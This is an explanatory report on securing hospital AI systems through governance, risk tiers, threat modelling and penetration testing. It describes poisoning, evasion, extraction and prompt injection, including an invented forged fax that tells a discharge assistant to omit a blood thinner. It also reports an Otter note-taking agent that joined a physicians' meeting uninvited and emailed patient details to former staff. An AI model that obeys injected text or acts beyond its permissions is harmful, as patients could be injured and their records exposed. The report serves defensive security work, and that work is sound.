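# Threat modelling, security architecture review and penetration testing for AI systems in healthcare networks

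## Hospital AI systems and three ways to examine their security

Hospitals use artificial intelligence to estimate which patients will deteriorate, mark suspicious areas on scans, draft clinical notes and, increasingly, carry out tasks in other software. Someone who tampers with such a system may be able to change a patient's treatment, read confidential records or halt a service that a ward depends on. Security teams have three established practices for finding weaknesses early. Threat modelling produces a structured account of what an attacker could do to a system, by which route and with what effect. A security architecture review checks whether the system's design places controls (protective measures such as access checks and filters) on the routes an attack must take. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. Engineers developed all three for ordinary software, and each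 needs adapting for a system that learned its behaviour from data.

### The AI in a hospital and the network around it

Predictive models are the type of AI that hospitals have used longest. They use values from a patient's record, such as age, pulse and blood results, to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis or readmission within a month. In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the United States used predictive AI in or through the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main patient record system. This was up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the US health department's office for technology policy. Use was more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%), according to a summary of the same survey in Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*

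Image-reading AI systems analyse X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and other medical images. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on attacks against healthcare AI, divides image-reading tasks into classification (whether an X-ray shows pneumonia), detection (where a nodule is) and segmentation (which pixels belong to a tumour).

Language models, which generate text, came later and spread quickly. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 US hospitals, 31.5% already had generative AI in the EHR and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Many of these tools are scribes that listen to a consultation and draft the note. By June 2025, 62.6% of the US hospitals that use Epic, a large EHR vendor, had adopted one, according to TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted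 ambient AI tools*.

An agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and calls other software to act, rather than only drafting text. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents, and those that hospitals build with Epic's tools, can now look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications.

Some AI enters hospitals without anyone there choosing it. The US Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026; "the HSCC guide") notes that some AI features arrive in medical devices and record systems through firmware upgrades or automatic updates, so no purchase prompts a review. The US Food and Drug Administration's public list of authorised AI-enabled devices has more than 1,000 entries.

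Research on attacks does not match how hospitals use AI. Predicting risk for inpatients is the most common use of predictive AI in US hospitals, but about 2% of the security work that Chang and colleagues surveyed dealt with disease risk prediction, while 41.1% dealt with diagnosis from images. A hospital will therefore find little research on attacks against its sepsis score.

All these systems join an existing network centred on the EHR. An image archive, usually called a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), stores scans and sends them to viewing stations. Laboratory analysers feed results into the record, and bedside monitors and infusion pumps report readings. Much of the AI runs outside the hospital, in vendors' clouds. A potassium result might travel from the analyser through routing software to the EHR, then to a model, and back to a nurse's screen as a risk score. At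 several points the data crosses a trust boundary, a line in a system diagram where data passes between parts with different privileges or owners. Anyone who can alter the result before it reaches the model can influence the score without access to the model itself.

Software makes most of these crossings by itself, gaining access with service accounts, keys, tokens and certificates, which are called non-human identities. A stolen key may expose at least as many records as a doctor's stolen password.

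### The three practices on ordinary software

Threat modelling starts from a description of the system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, sets out four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. In OWASP SAMM, a widely used scheme for improving software security, the product's owner, architects and testers are among those who do the exercise together. They annotate a diagram, go through a checklist of threat types and rank the design flaws they find. They then list the threats in writing, with a proposed remedy for each, and add the flaws to the same queue as other defects. Teams usually do this during design, and return to it when the technology changes or the software moves to a new environment. Mature organisations also review old models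 about once a year.

An architecture review takes the design and, ideally, the threat model as its inputs. Reviewers following OWASP SAMM's *Architecture Assessment* check each interface in the design against the security requirements and trace how data flows between components. They then look for the part of the design that counters each listed threat, and record a finding if they can't find one. The review can happen before anyone has written much code, which saves rework, and reviewers update the findings as the design changes.

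A penetration test requires a running system. *Penetration Testing*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition that describes "real attacks on real systems and data" with the tools actual attackers use. Most tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses, because two minor faults together can give more access than either alone. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* lists the phases as planning and reconnaissance, scanning, exploitation, an account of what an intruder could do once inside, and a report. The report contains the findings, the evidence for them and recommended repairs. Testers work within an agreed scope, either late in development before launch or at intervals afterwards.

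For a website where patients book appointments, the threat model might record that a patient could change the booking number in a web address and read somebody else's appointment. Reviewers would then ask which component checks that a booking belongs to the person who has logged in. They might find that only the web page does, while the database behind it answers any request. A penetration tester would log in as one patient, request another's booking and keep a copy of whatever came back. The flaw costs least to fix during design, but only the test shows whether it exists in the finished product.

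### What machine learning changes

A reviewer can read the rule that a programmer wrote to control who sees which booking, but a sepsis model's behaviour depends on numerical weights that a training procedure fitted to past records. The history of the data therefore matters as much as the code. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, explains that this makes tampering hard to detect, because after an attacker corrupts the training data, the model's wrong answers look like its ordinary ones and standard validation does not tell them apart. Widely used learning algorithms also lack the security proofs that some cryptography has, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025). Most defences have only been shown to work in tests, and a new attack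 can defeat them.

Language models add a further difficulty because they receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the program's command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable separation, so a model may follow a sentence in a referral letter as if it were an instruction.

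Outputs also vary between runs, because a language model usually picks each word partly by chance. The tester's habit of trying an attack once and recording the result is therefore unreliable. Suppose a hidden instruction has a 5% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 to pass 95%. An attacker who can send faxes all year can make many attempts.

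A vendor can also retrain a model without changing its interface or the hospital's own code, so that a patient whose score would have set off an alert last week no longer does so. The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that such changes in clinical behaviour may not be immediately apparent. They can also make the hospital's security documents out of date. A change in technology should prompt a review of the threat model, but the hospital can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

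The main attacks that exploit these properties have settled names. The definitions below largely follow Vassilev and colleagues; the hospital examples are illustrations.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data a model learns from or retrieves, so that it later errs as the attacker wishes | An insider slips mislabelled X-rays into a training set |
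| Evasion | Alters an input at the moment of use so that the model misjudges it, often by changes too small for a person to notice | Faint changes to a scan's pixels hide a tumour from the image reader |
| Model inversion | Works backwards from a model to reconstruct typical features of its training data | Repeated queries yield a face resembling those in a set of clinical photographs |
| Membership inference | Determines whether a particular record was in the training data | A model trained only on people with a rare disease gives away that a named person has it |
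| Model extraction | Queries a model many times to recover its details or build a copy that performs similarly | An attacker copies an image reader, then rehearses evasion on the copy |
| Direct prompt injection | Types text that makes a language model follow the attacker's instructions | A user talks a patient chatbot out of its restrictions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides such text in material that the model will read | A referral letter carries a line of white text on a white page |

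An ordinary penetration test may cover none of these. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of a model's behaviour rather than of the computers around it, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends it as a separate exercise for higher-risk systems. The security of those computers still matters, because an attacker with the password to the training data store only needs to know which files to change to poison a model.

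### Why hospitals are a special setting

A security failure in a hospital AI system can harm patients, as well as lose money or expose private data. A wrong output can delay a diagnosis or put the wrong dose on a chart. An outage can also do harm, since staff who have come to rely on an alert may be slower to notice a failing patient without it. The risk to patients limits how testers can work, because a network scan that freezes an infusion pump endangers the patient attached to it.

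Hospitals also keep equipment for a long time. Chang and colleagues describe criminals who exploit known weaknesses in image archives and in operating systems as old as Windows XP, which many hospitals still ran at the time. New AI systems often take their data from these machines. However well the vendor protects an image reader, it will still analyse whatever scan a compromised archive sends it.

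Much of the technology belongs to outside vendors. Eighty per cent of the hospitals in a survey summarised by Becker's Hospital Review used predictive models from their EHR vendor. A hospital in that position typically cannot inspect the weights or the training data, and it needs the vendor's permission before penetration testing the vendor's servers. Shared suppliers can also spread damage across hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues describe a scenario in which one poisoned model from a single vendor reaches between 50 and 200 institutions. This is a projection, not a real incident, but a poisoned model would only need to be widely used to spread this way.

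### An invented example: the discharge assistant

The discharge assistant is an invented example of a language model that a vendor hosts in its own cloud. When a clinician prepares to send a patient home, the assistant reads the patient's EHR (notes, results and current medicines) and any faxes from other clinics and pharmacies. It then drafts a discharge summary and proposes medication orders, which wait in the EHR until the clinician signs them. Protected health information (PHI), the identifiable patient data that US privacy law covers, therefore leaves the hospital's network, and text that may become a prescription comes back.

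Real products come close to this. In September 2026, OpenAI and Epic announced a connection that lets clinicians question the Epic record through ChatGPT. Physicians rated 99.1% of responses as safe across 4,363 ratings in OpenAI's evaluation, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. That is a good result for everyday clinical questions but a poor guide to security, because an attacker deliberately tries to produce the other 0.9%. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has put an AI scribe, which can also recommend follow-up orders, into more than 75 medical centres, according to TechTarget's *VA deploys Abridge's AI scribing tool amid EHR modernization*.

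Faxes are the obvious worry with the invented assistant because almost anyone can send one. A forged letter from a clinic might contain a line telling the model to leave the patient's blood thinner off the medication list, and a tired doctor might sign the result. A threat model should include this route, an architecture review should identify any controls between the fax and the proposed order, and penetration testers should attempt the attack many times.

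If the attack works, somebody has to decide whether the hospital switches the assistant off, restricts it to the EHR, or keeps using it while the vendor prepares a repair. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts governance first because the hospital may never have given anyone the authority to choose. The Threat Modeling Manifesto suggests the opposite, since it says everyone should do threat modelling, and OWASP SAMM asks for little more than a whiteboard or a piece of paper to begin. It remains an open question whether a hospital must settle who owns a system and who may accept its risks before these practices can do much good, or whether a few people with a diagram can start now and let their findings force those decisions.

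## Ownership, inventory and risk tiers before a review begins

Before reviewing a system, a security team needs an inventory that lists it, an owner who can grant access and answer for the findings, and a risk tier to help decide whether to spend an hour or a month on it. The HSCC guide contains a procedure for each and recommends that hospitals have them in place before any threat modelling, architecture review or penetration testing begins.

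### The guide and its authors

The Health Sector Coordinating Council is a government-recognised advisory body whose cybersecurity working group has almost 500 member organisations, including hospitals, insurers, device makers and software companies. The working group released the guide, dated May 2026, on 1 June, according to the council's *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). Ed Gaudet of Censinet, Bill Reid of Google and Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health led the writing. Other contributors work for Columbia Memorial Hospital and for device makers such as Philips and BD, so some of the companies whose products hospitals would review helped write the advice.

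The document is voluntary. It uses "must" for a baseline requirement, "should" for a strong recommendation and "may" for an optional extra, but even a "must" is binding only if a hospital makes it an internal rule. Much of the document consists of templates for hospitals to fill in, including a policy, a scoring form and a blank threat model. A companion volume, the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026), came out on 15 April. It covers AI that hospitals buy from others and gives more detail on how to find and score AI.

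Under the policy template, the system owner submits a request, a preliminary screening assigns a risk tier, and staff assess the system at a depth that matches the tier. A committee then approves the system, approves it with conditions or rejects it.

### Finding the AI and writing it down

An inventory entry under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's policy template records the system's name, vendor and owner, whether it is in use and whether its purpose is clinical. It also lists the data the system processes, the other systems it connects to, its risk tier, the date of its last assessment and the regulations that apply. For an agent, staff must also record which tools it can call, whether anyone can undo its actions, whether it passes work to other agents and how quickly a person can stop it. The council also wants hospitals to list each system's non-human identities.

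For the invented discharge assistant, the entry might name the head of hospital medicine as system owner and list the EHR and the fax server as connections. It might also record one service account that reads charts and another that places draft orders in the EHR. Those two accounts would be more useful to a reviewer than the product's name, because they show what an attacker could do with a stolen key.

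Discovery begins with interviews, in which someone asks each department head what AI the department uses, including AI inside larger products. The companion guide adds several technical searches:

- Network staff look for traffic to known AI services, and for DNS queries (the lookups that turn a web name into a numerical address) to AI-related domains.
- They check software inventories for packages that programmers use to build models, such as TensorFlow, and watch for programs that use unusual amounts of processing power.
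- They compare the hospital's list of medical devices with the FDA's list of AI-enabled ones.
- They reread any exceptions that the hospital granted earlier for particular uses of AI.

Each search misses some AI. When an EHR vendor switches on an AI feature in its own cloud, the hospital may see no unfamiliar traffic, because its computers already exchange data with that vendor all day. The hospital's monitoring also doesn't cover a clinician's own phone on a mobile network. The FDA's list leaves out software the agency does not regulate, which includes many scribes, and the council warns that the list may be incomplete even for devices. The companion guide's sample policy keeps embedded AI switched off until the governance committee has reviewed it, but this only works if the vendor announces the feature and provides a way to turn it off.

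An unapproved agent can do damage without anyone breaking in, as a 2024 incident in Ontario shows. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how an Otter note-taking agent joined a meeting of hospital physicians through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. A traffic search might well have missed the agent, since a note-taker that runs on its maker's servers can look like another participant in the call.

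Undiscovered AI tools cannot be counted directly, but recent surveys suggest that there are many. Imprivata, which sells access management software, commissioned a poll of 250 US healthcare leaders. Nearly three-quarters of their organisations deploy AI tools or agents without formal IT approval at least sometimes, according to Gliadkovskaya (2026), in *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval*. This figure does not measure the share of tools that lack approval, because a hospital where this happened once counts the same as one where it happens every week.

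TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* also reported, from the same poll, that 37% of respondents had an ad hoc or unapproved way of giving agents their identities and permissions. In organisations with a chief AI officer, 73% of leaders reported that agents can go live without IT approval, against 54% in organisations with a chief information officer. This may only mean that organisations with more agents are more likely to appoint a chief AI officer, but it does not suggest that appointing one fixes the problem.

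In a survey by Paubox, an email security company, nearly nine in ten healthcare leaders said that before launch, their security or compliance teams always or usually check AI-written code that will touch patient data. Yet seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling such data without the knowledge of IT or security. Help Net Security's *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (2026) points out that both can be true, because a review covers only the code that someone submits. More than half of the leaders also said that AI-generated code had contributed to passwords or keys being left in the code itself. Such a key is a non-human identity that probably appears in no inventory. Records are incomplete even for the agents that hospitals know about. About 66% of healthcare respondents to a survey by the security company Semperis said their organisations register, authenticate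 and authorise AI identities, according to TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap*.

Staff mostly turn to unapproved tools because they want to work faster. TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows* cites a 2025 Wolters Kluwer Health survey in which 40% of healthcare professionals had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. Procurement and security clearance can take months or years. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, told TechTarget that hospitals built AI governance for predictive models, one use case at a time, and that this approach doesn't work for generative AI. Mount Sinai is instead expanding secure access to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini through single sign-on, which gives staff approved alternatives.

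Nadkarni's complaint applies to the HSCC guide as well. Every extra form slows the official route, and that delay is one reason tools go missing from the inventory. Rules also do little if staff have never seen them. TechTarget's *Survey* reports that only 27% of the 355 doctors and nurses Ipsos polled in March 2026 said their organisation had published a policy on generative AI. Some of the others may work in hospitals that have a policy they haven't seen.

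### Who does the work and who answers for it

The guide's responsibility matrix shows which roles do each task, which role is accountable for the result, and which roles are consulted or informed. The rows that matter most for security review are below. CIO stands for chief information officer and CISO for chief information security officer.

| Task | Does the work | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
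|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding AI systems | IT asset management, security, clinical engineering | CIO | Department heads, clinical informatics, procurement | CISO, governance committee |
| Assigning the risk tier | Security team, business owner | CISO | Clinical leaders, privacy, compliance, patient safety | Governance committee, senior management |
| Threat modelling and AI red teaming | Security team, data science | CISO | AI programme lead, business owner, clinical informatics | Governance committee |
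| Final testing and approval to go live | Business owner, IT, quality | Governance committee | Chief medical officer, CISO, privacy, patient safety, vendor | Senior management; the board for critical systems |

It makes sense for the CISO to answer for threat modelling, since few committees could judge whether an attack on a service account is realistic. But in the last row of the matrix, the go-live decision belongs to a committee that took no part in the threat modelling. If the committee is told only that the threat model is complete, its members could approve the discharge assistant without learning that a forged fax might change a medication list. The matrix does at least require the CISO to be consulted on the go-live decision.

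The business owner, the matrix's nearest equivalent to the system owner, is also only consulted on the threat model. This role looks too weak for a clinical system. Security staff can work out that a forged fax reaches the model, but somebody from the wards has to judge whether a doctor at the end of a shift would notice a missing blood thinner. The guide's blank threat model has a sign-off line for the governance committee, the security lead or the clinical lead, which a hospital could use to give clinicians or the committee a bigger role than the matrix does.

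Neither architecture review nor penetration testing has its own row in the matrix. The guide's policy template assigns architecture review to the CIO. Penetration testing might fall under "security assessment", but that row also covers the privacy assessment and lists both the chief privacy officer and the CISO as accountable. A hospital that adopts the matrix should decide who is accountable for each practice before the first test, because a tester who finds an open route into the EHR needs to know whom to call.

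The council also varies the arrangements by the size of the hospital.

| Hospital | Who governs AI | What happens to high and critical systems |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 200 beds) | An existing quality, patient safety or compliance committee, with a liaison who may be part-time | Having even one may be a reason to form a dedicated committee, as may having five or more active AI systems |
| Medium (200–500 beds) | A standing subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members | The subcommittee passes the decision to its parent committee or to executives |
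| Large (500 beds or more) | A dedicated committee with a charter, reporting to the board or a board-level committee | The committee draws on working groups for clinical, cybersecurity, ethics and vendor review |

In a small hospital, the liaison may well be the CISO. One person could then assign the risk tier, build the threat model, be accountable for it and report on it to a committee that mostly deals with infection rates. The council accepts that small organisations will merge roles, but asks for clinical, security and privacy perspectives in every AI governance decision. That requirement is the part of the matrix most worth keeping, because a nurse manager and a privacy officer can question a CISO's assumptions even if neither could build the threat model.

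Expertise is harder for a committee to supply. The guide's lists of minimum controls for the three sizes of hospital do not include threat modelling by name, and only the list for large hospitals includes an internal testing capability. Small hospitals have a "privacy/security review" and can rely on vendors' test reports, with some targeted testing of their own connections, even though the discharge assistant would be no safer there than in a large hospital.

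### Scoring a system

The tier comes from a form with five factors, each worth 0 to 3 points. A total of 0–4 makes a system low risk, 5–8 medium, 9–12 high and 13–15 critical.

One factor is autonomy, which the guide divides into five levels. At Level 1 the AI only supports a person, as a spelling checker does. At Level 2 it carries out complex tasks but a person must approve its actions, and at Level 3 it acts by itself within set limits while a person supervises. At Level 4 it refers only exceptional cases to people, and at Level 5 it has no human oversight. The last column below gives one plausible scoring of the invented discharge assistant.

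| Factor | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Discharge assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient safety impact | None | Indirect | Moderate | High and direct | 2 |
| Influence over clinical decisions | None | Informs | Shapes | Drives | 2 |
| Autonomy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | None | Limited | PHI or other personal data | PHI at scale, or highly sensitive data | 2 |
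| Equity and bias risk | Minimal | Possible | Likely | High impact on a population | 1 |
| **Total** | | | | | **8 (medium)** |

The assistant scores 1 for autonomy because a clinician signs every order. Its data score is easier to dispute. The assistant opens one chart at a time, but a hospital that discharges 15,000 patients a year would send 15,000 charts to the vendor's cloud, and the guide sets no numerical threshold for "at scale". If the scorers settle on 3 for data, the total becomes 9 and the assistant is high risk.

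That point matters because the council recommends independent penetration testing for high and critical systems, including AI-specific attacks such as prompt injection. It also recommends red teaming before launch, after every material update to the model and at least once a year. The matrix labels threat modelling and red teaming "High/Critical" too, although the companion guide treats AI-specific threat modelling as an ordinary step in deploying a vendor's system. At 8 points, the hospital could launch the assistant without anyone testing it against the forged fax.

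Because 8 is the top of the medium band, one more point on any factor has the same effect. Rating unequal performance between patient groups as likely rather than possible would therefore trigger a penetration test, although fairness has little to do with how easily an attacker could get in. The department that wants the system also proposes the preliminary tier, and it has an obvious reason to prefer a score of 8 to 9. The CISO is accountable for the final tier, which gives some protection against a score that is too low.

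### Where the tiers go wrong

The guide's policy template also describes each tier in words, which conflicts with the guide's other way of assigning tiers. In the template, high-risk systems influence clinical workflows and handle significant amounts of PHI, which fits the discharge assistant well. Critical systems include those that handle PHI on a large scale, which would also fit if 15,000 charts a year counts as large. The middle tier is for administrative automation with limited PHI, which plainly doesn't describe the assistant. Careful reviewers using the same guide could therefore rate the assistant medium, high or critical.

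The companion guide uses the same five factors and bands, but if the score and the definitions disagree, the hospital takes the higher tier. Its examples of high-impact AI include automated medication dosing recommendations, which are close to what the assistant produces, so this rule would put the assistant in the high tier. The guide also lists triggers that make a system critical whatever its score, and one of these is that failure could cause severe harm or death. Read literally, this trigger would make the assistant critical, because leaving out a blood thinner can lead to a fatal stroke. It would also make almost every clinical model critical, including an ordinary sepsis score, so the tiers would separate very few systems. Reserving the trigger for systems that are likely to cause such harm would leave the assistant at high, which seems right for software that reads faxes from unknown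 senders and proposes drugs.

The higher-tier rule also prevents low scores from hiding a high one when they are added together. A dosing tool might score 3 for safety and 3 for influence, yet total only 6 if it used no personal data, left every decision to a person and raised no fairness concerns. That total would put it in the medium tier, even though its potential to harm a patient would have the highest score the form allows.

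Neither document scores how far a system can reach across the network. A hypothetical chatbot that answers staff questions about rotas and books meeting rooms would score 0 each for safety, influence and equity, 2 for autonomy because it makes bookings by itself, and 1 for data. Its total of 3 would make it low risk. But if its service account could also read shared drives, search the staff directory and send email, an attacker who took control of the chatbot through prompt injection could look for passwords in old files and send convincing messages from inside the hospital. Even if the scorers noticed patient records on the shared drives and raised data to 3, the total would be 5, which is medium risk and still below the level at which the council recommends AI-specific testing.

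The council warns that a Level 2 system that can call tools may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that cannot, and its inventory entry for an agent records the tools the agent can use. The scoring form has a space for the system's connections but awards no points for them. The chatbot would still get some attention, since the companion guide lists a security and privacy review as a minimum control for every tier, and an ordinary network test might cover the server it runs on. But nobody would have to test whether an attacker could use it against its owners. A hospital could close this gap by adding its own rule, such as rating a system high whenever its credentials can change data in a clinical system or give access to many other systems.

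### A first threat model before the tier is final

Using the tier to set the depth of a review is also circular, because the review may show that the tier was wrong. Suppose the discharge assistant's second service account can file final orders as well as drafts, and only the clinicians' screen enforces the signature. An attacker with that account's key could then place an order that no clinician had seen. The assistant's real autonomy would be closer to Level 3, its total would be 9, and it would qualify for independent testing. An architecture review would probably catch the fault if the reviewers examined the account's permissions, but they are less likely to do so under a medium rating because it gives them less time for the review.

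The council allows a system's tier to change. Hospitals reassess systems on a schedule, and incidents or reports from clinicians can also prompt a new rating. But most of these reassessments happen after launch, when patients are already exposed to the fault. The matrix also places threat modelling in its fourth phase, after procurement and contracting in the third. By then, the hospital has lost much of its power to ask the vendor for a different design.

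A short, provisional threat model at the time of the request would ease both problems. The system owner, a security engineer, a clinician and someone who understands the EHR connections could spend an hour with a diagram, marking every place where an outsider can feed text or data to the model. They would also list each account with the most its permissions allow, and ask what would happen to a patient if a wrong output went unnoticed. For the discharge assistant, the group should find the fax line and ask whether the second account can file final orders. Until the vendor shows that it can't, the group scores autonomy as 2 and the assistant goes forward as high risk. The exercise would also reveal the chatbot's access to the shared drives, which would give the hospital a reason to test it despite its 3 points.

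People with little practice will miss things in an hour, and an incomplete threat model could falsely reassure staff. To guard against this, the hospital can let the provisional model raise a tier but never lower it, and repeat the scoring whenever a later finding changes one of the factors. Time is the more serious objection, because a hospital with a hundred AI systems would need a hundred of these meetings, and any delay gives staff another reason to go around the process. The hospital could hold meetings only for systems that take in material from outside the hospital or have credentials for another system, which staff can check in the inventory. A small hospital could start this way with a named owner and a few colleagues, before it had a committee or a charter, although the council would have it finish the governance first.

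## Threat modelling: mapping the system and listing the attacks

In a full threat model, the team checks each part of the system diagram against a fixed set of threat types, then adds attacks specific to AI. This depends less on luck than spending an hour with the diagram, when the team may find the fax line and the service account with too many permissions, but only if somebody happens to think of them.

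### Drawing the system

Teams usually draw a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people or systems that the team does not control. Processes are software that acts on data, data stores hold it, and data flows are arrows that show where it moves.

A diagram of the invented discharge assistant fits on one page. It has two external entities, the person who sends a fax and the clinician who signs the orders. The processes are the fax server, the language model in the vendor's cloud and a connector, which is hospital software that collects material for the model and files its output. The data stores are the EHR and the vendor's log of past requests.

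Nine data flows join these elements. A fax travels from the sender to the fax server and then to the connector. The connector also reads the chart from the EHR, sends everything to the language model, receives a draft and files it in the EHR. The clinician reads the draft there and sends back a signature. The vendor's software copies each request into the log.

A trust boundary belongs between the phone line and the fax server, because anyone can send a fax. Another surrounds the vendor's cloud, and both the outgoing request and the returning draft cross it. A third belongs at the clinician's signature, because privileges change there even though no data leaves the hospital. The pharmacy acts on an order only once it is signed.

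### Six kinds of threat

STRIDE is a checklist from Microsoft whose name comes from the initials of six kinds of threat. Some apply only to certain elements.

| Category | What the attacker does | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be another person or system | Entities, processes |
| Tampering | Changes data or software | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Entities, processes, data stores |
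| Information disclosure | Reads data without permission | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Makes a service slow or unavailable | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights beyond those allowed | Processes |

For each element, the team asks how an attacker could carry out each threat that applies to it. For the discharge assistant, this means 57 questions: 4 for the two entities, 18 for the three processes, 8 for the two data stores and 27 for the nine flows. For large systems, a shorter variant covers only the flows that cross a trust boundary.

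How the team draws the language model determines which of these questions they ask about it. In their 2025 study, *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, Nagaraja and Bahsi drew the model as a process because it actively handles requests, so all six categories applied. They ran the model on the organisation's own computers. If they had reached it through an outside company's interface, they would have drawn it as an external entity, with spoofing and repudiation as the main threats.

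A vendor hosts the discharge assistant, but drawing its language model as an external entity would be a mistake. Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering, a category that does not apply to external entities. The team might still find the attack when it examines the arrow leading to the model, but it would have one less chance. A hospital should draw the model as a process even if it can't see inside, and write "ask the vendor" beside the questions it can't answer.

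### Adding attacks on AI

STRIDE is older than today's language models, and its "tampering" category is too broad to remind anyone of membership inference or a poisoned training set. Two public catalogues list more specific attacks.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's intermediate aims, such as gaining access to an AI model. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a threat model should record which version it used. The data file for MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is version 2026.07. Cunningham and Dotter describe a project that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them concerning agents and language models. HCA Healthcare, a large US hospital company,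 was one of the contributors.

ATLAS also rates the evidence behind each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines feasible, the lowest level, as having worked in a research or academic setting. A team with a long list can use the ratings to decide what to read first, but it shouldn't delete every technique rated feasible. Researchers have hardly studied attacks on risk prediction, so a low rating there may only mean that few people have tried them.

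OWASP, an open community that publishes free security guidance, maintains a list of the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. The current edition, from OWASP (2026), is dated 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the new order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (an AI system can do more than its task requires)
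4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (excessive use that runs up costs or blocks the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the indexes that a language model searches for documents)
10. Improper output handling

The order changes between editions, so referring to a risk by its number can cause confusion. Number 6 was sensitive information disclosure in the edition that Nagaraja and Bahsi used, and excessive agency in the table that the Health Sector Coordinating Council published in May 2026. It is now unbounded consumption. If a hospital asks a vendor about "LLM06", the vendor could truthfully answer about a different risk, so the hospital should write out the risk's name.

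Neither catalogue replaces the other. Nagaraja and Bahsi compared them in 2024, found no direct ATLAS equivalent for excessive agency or unsafe output handling, and added both from OWASP. Both are among the more important entries for the discharge assistant, because its output can become a prescription.

### Two threat models from 2025

Nagaraja and Bahsi applied this method to a chat assistant for patients and doctors. Bahsi had also worked with Janno Jaal on *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, which examines a remote monitoring system that uses conventional machine learning. Sensors at home send blood sugar, heart rate and oxygen readings to a medical institution, where an AI model makes predictions from them.

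| | Nagaraja and Bahsi | Jaal and Bahsi |
|---|---|---|
| AI | A ready-made language model | A predictive model that the institution trains itself |
| External entities | 5 | 2 |
| Processes | 7 | 10 |
| Data stores | 4 | 2 |
| Data flows | 33 | 25 |
| Trust boundaries | 8 | 6 |
| Threat families | Conventional, adversarial, conversational | Conventional, adversarial |

The chat assistant has five main components. Users type into a web application, and a healthcare platform holds the patient database. An orchestrator plans the steps needed to answer a question and fetches what each step requires. It can use external resources (a translator, a medical knowledge base and other analysis tools) and sends prompts to the language model component. That component also includes software for installing new versions and monitoring performance.

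Four of the eight trust boundaries surround the users, the healthcare platform, the orchestrator and the external resources. The other four concern the language model: its inputs and outputs, the outside repository that supplies new versions, the software that manages those versions, and the logs.

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats into three families. Conventional threats, such as stolen passwords and intercepted traffic, could affect any software. Adversarial threats target a machine learning model, for instance by extracting private data from it. Conversational threats work through the text a language model reads, and include direct and indirect prompt injection. The sorting is loose in places. For example, they classify a fake software update as an adversarial threat, although an ordinary program could receive one too.

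The families are still useful for deciding who should fix what. Prompt injection appears twice in the analysis, on the flow from the user to the web application and in the language model. Security staff can filter the incoming text, and data scientists can train the model to reject injected instructions. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that these two groups often work separately, so each may assume the other has dealt with the problem.

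Much of the danger in the monitoring system comes from training. Jaal and Bahsi found 18 threats to its machine learning parts, eight adversarial and ten conventional. They put a boundary between data labelling and AI model training because different teams may do them, and an attacker who changes the labels can poison every later stage. They also show how a conventional attack can help an attacker carry out an adversarial one. An intruder who eavesdrops on enough queries and predictions could copy the AI model and use the copy to practise evading the original.

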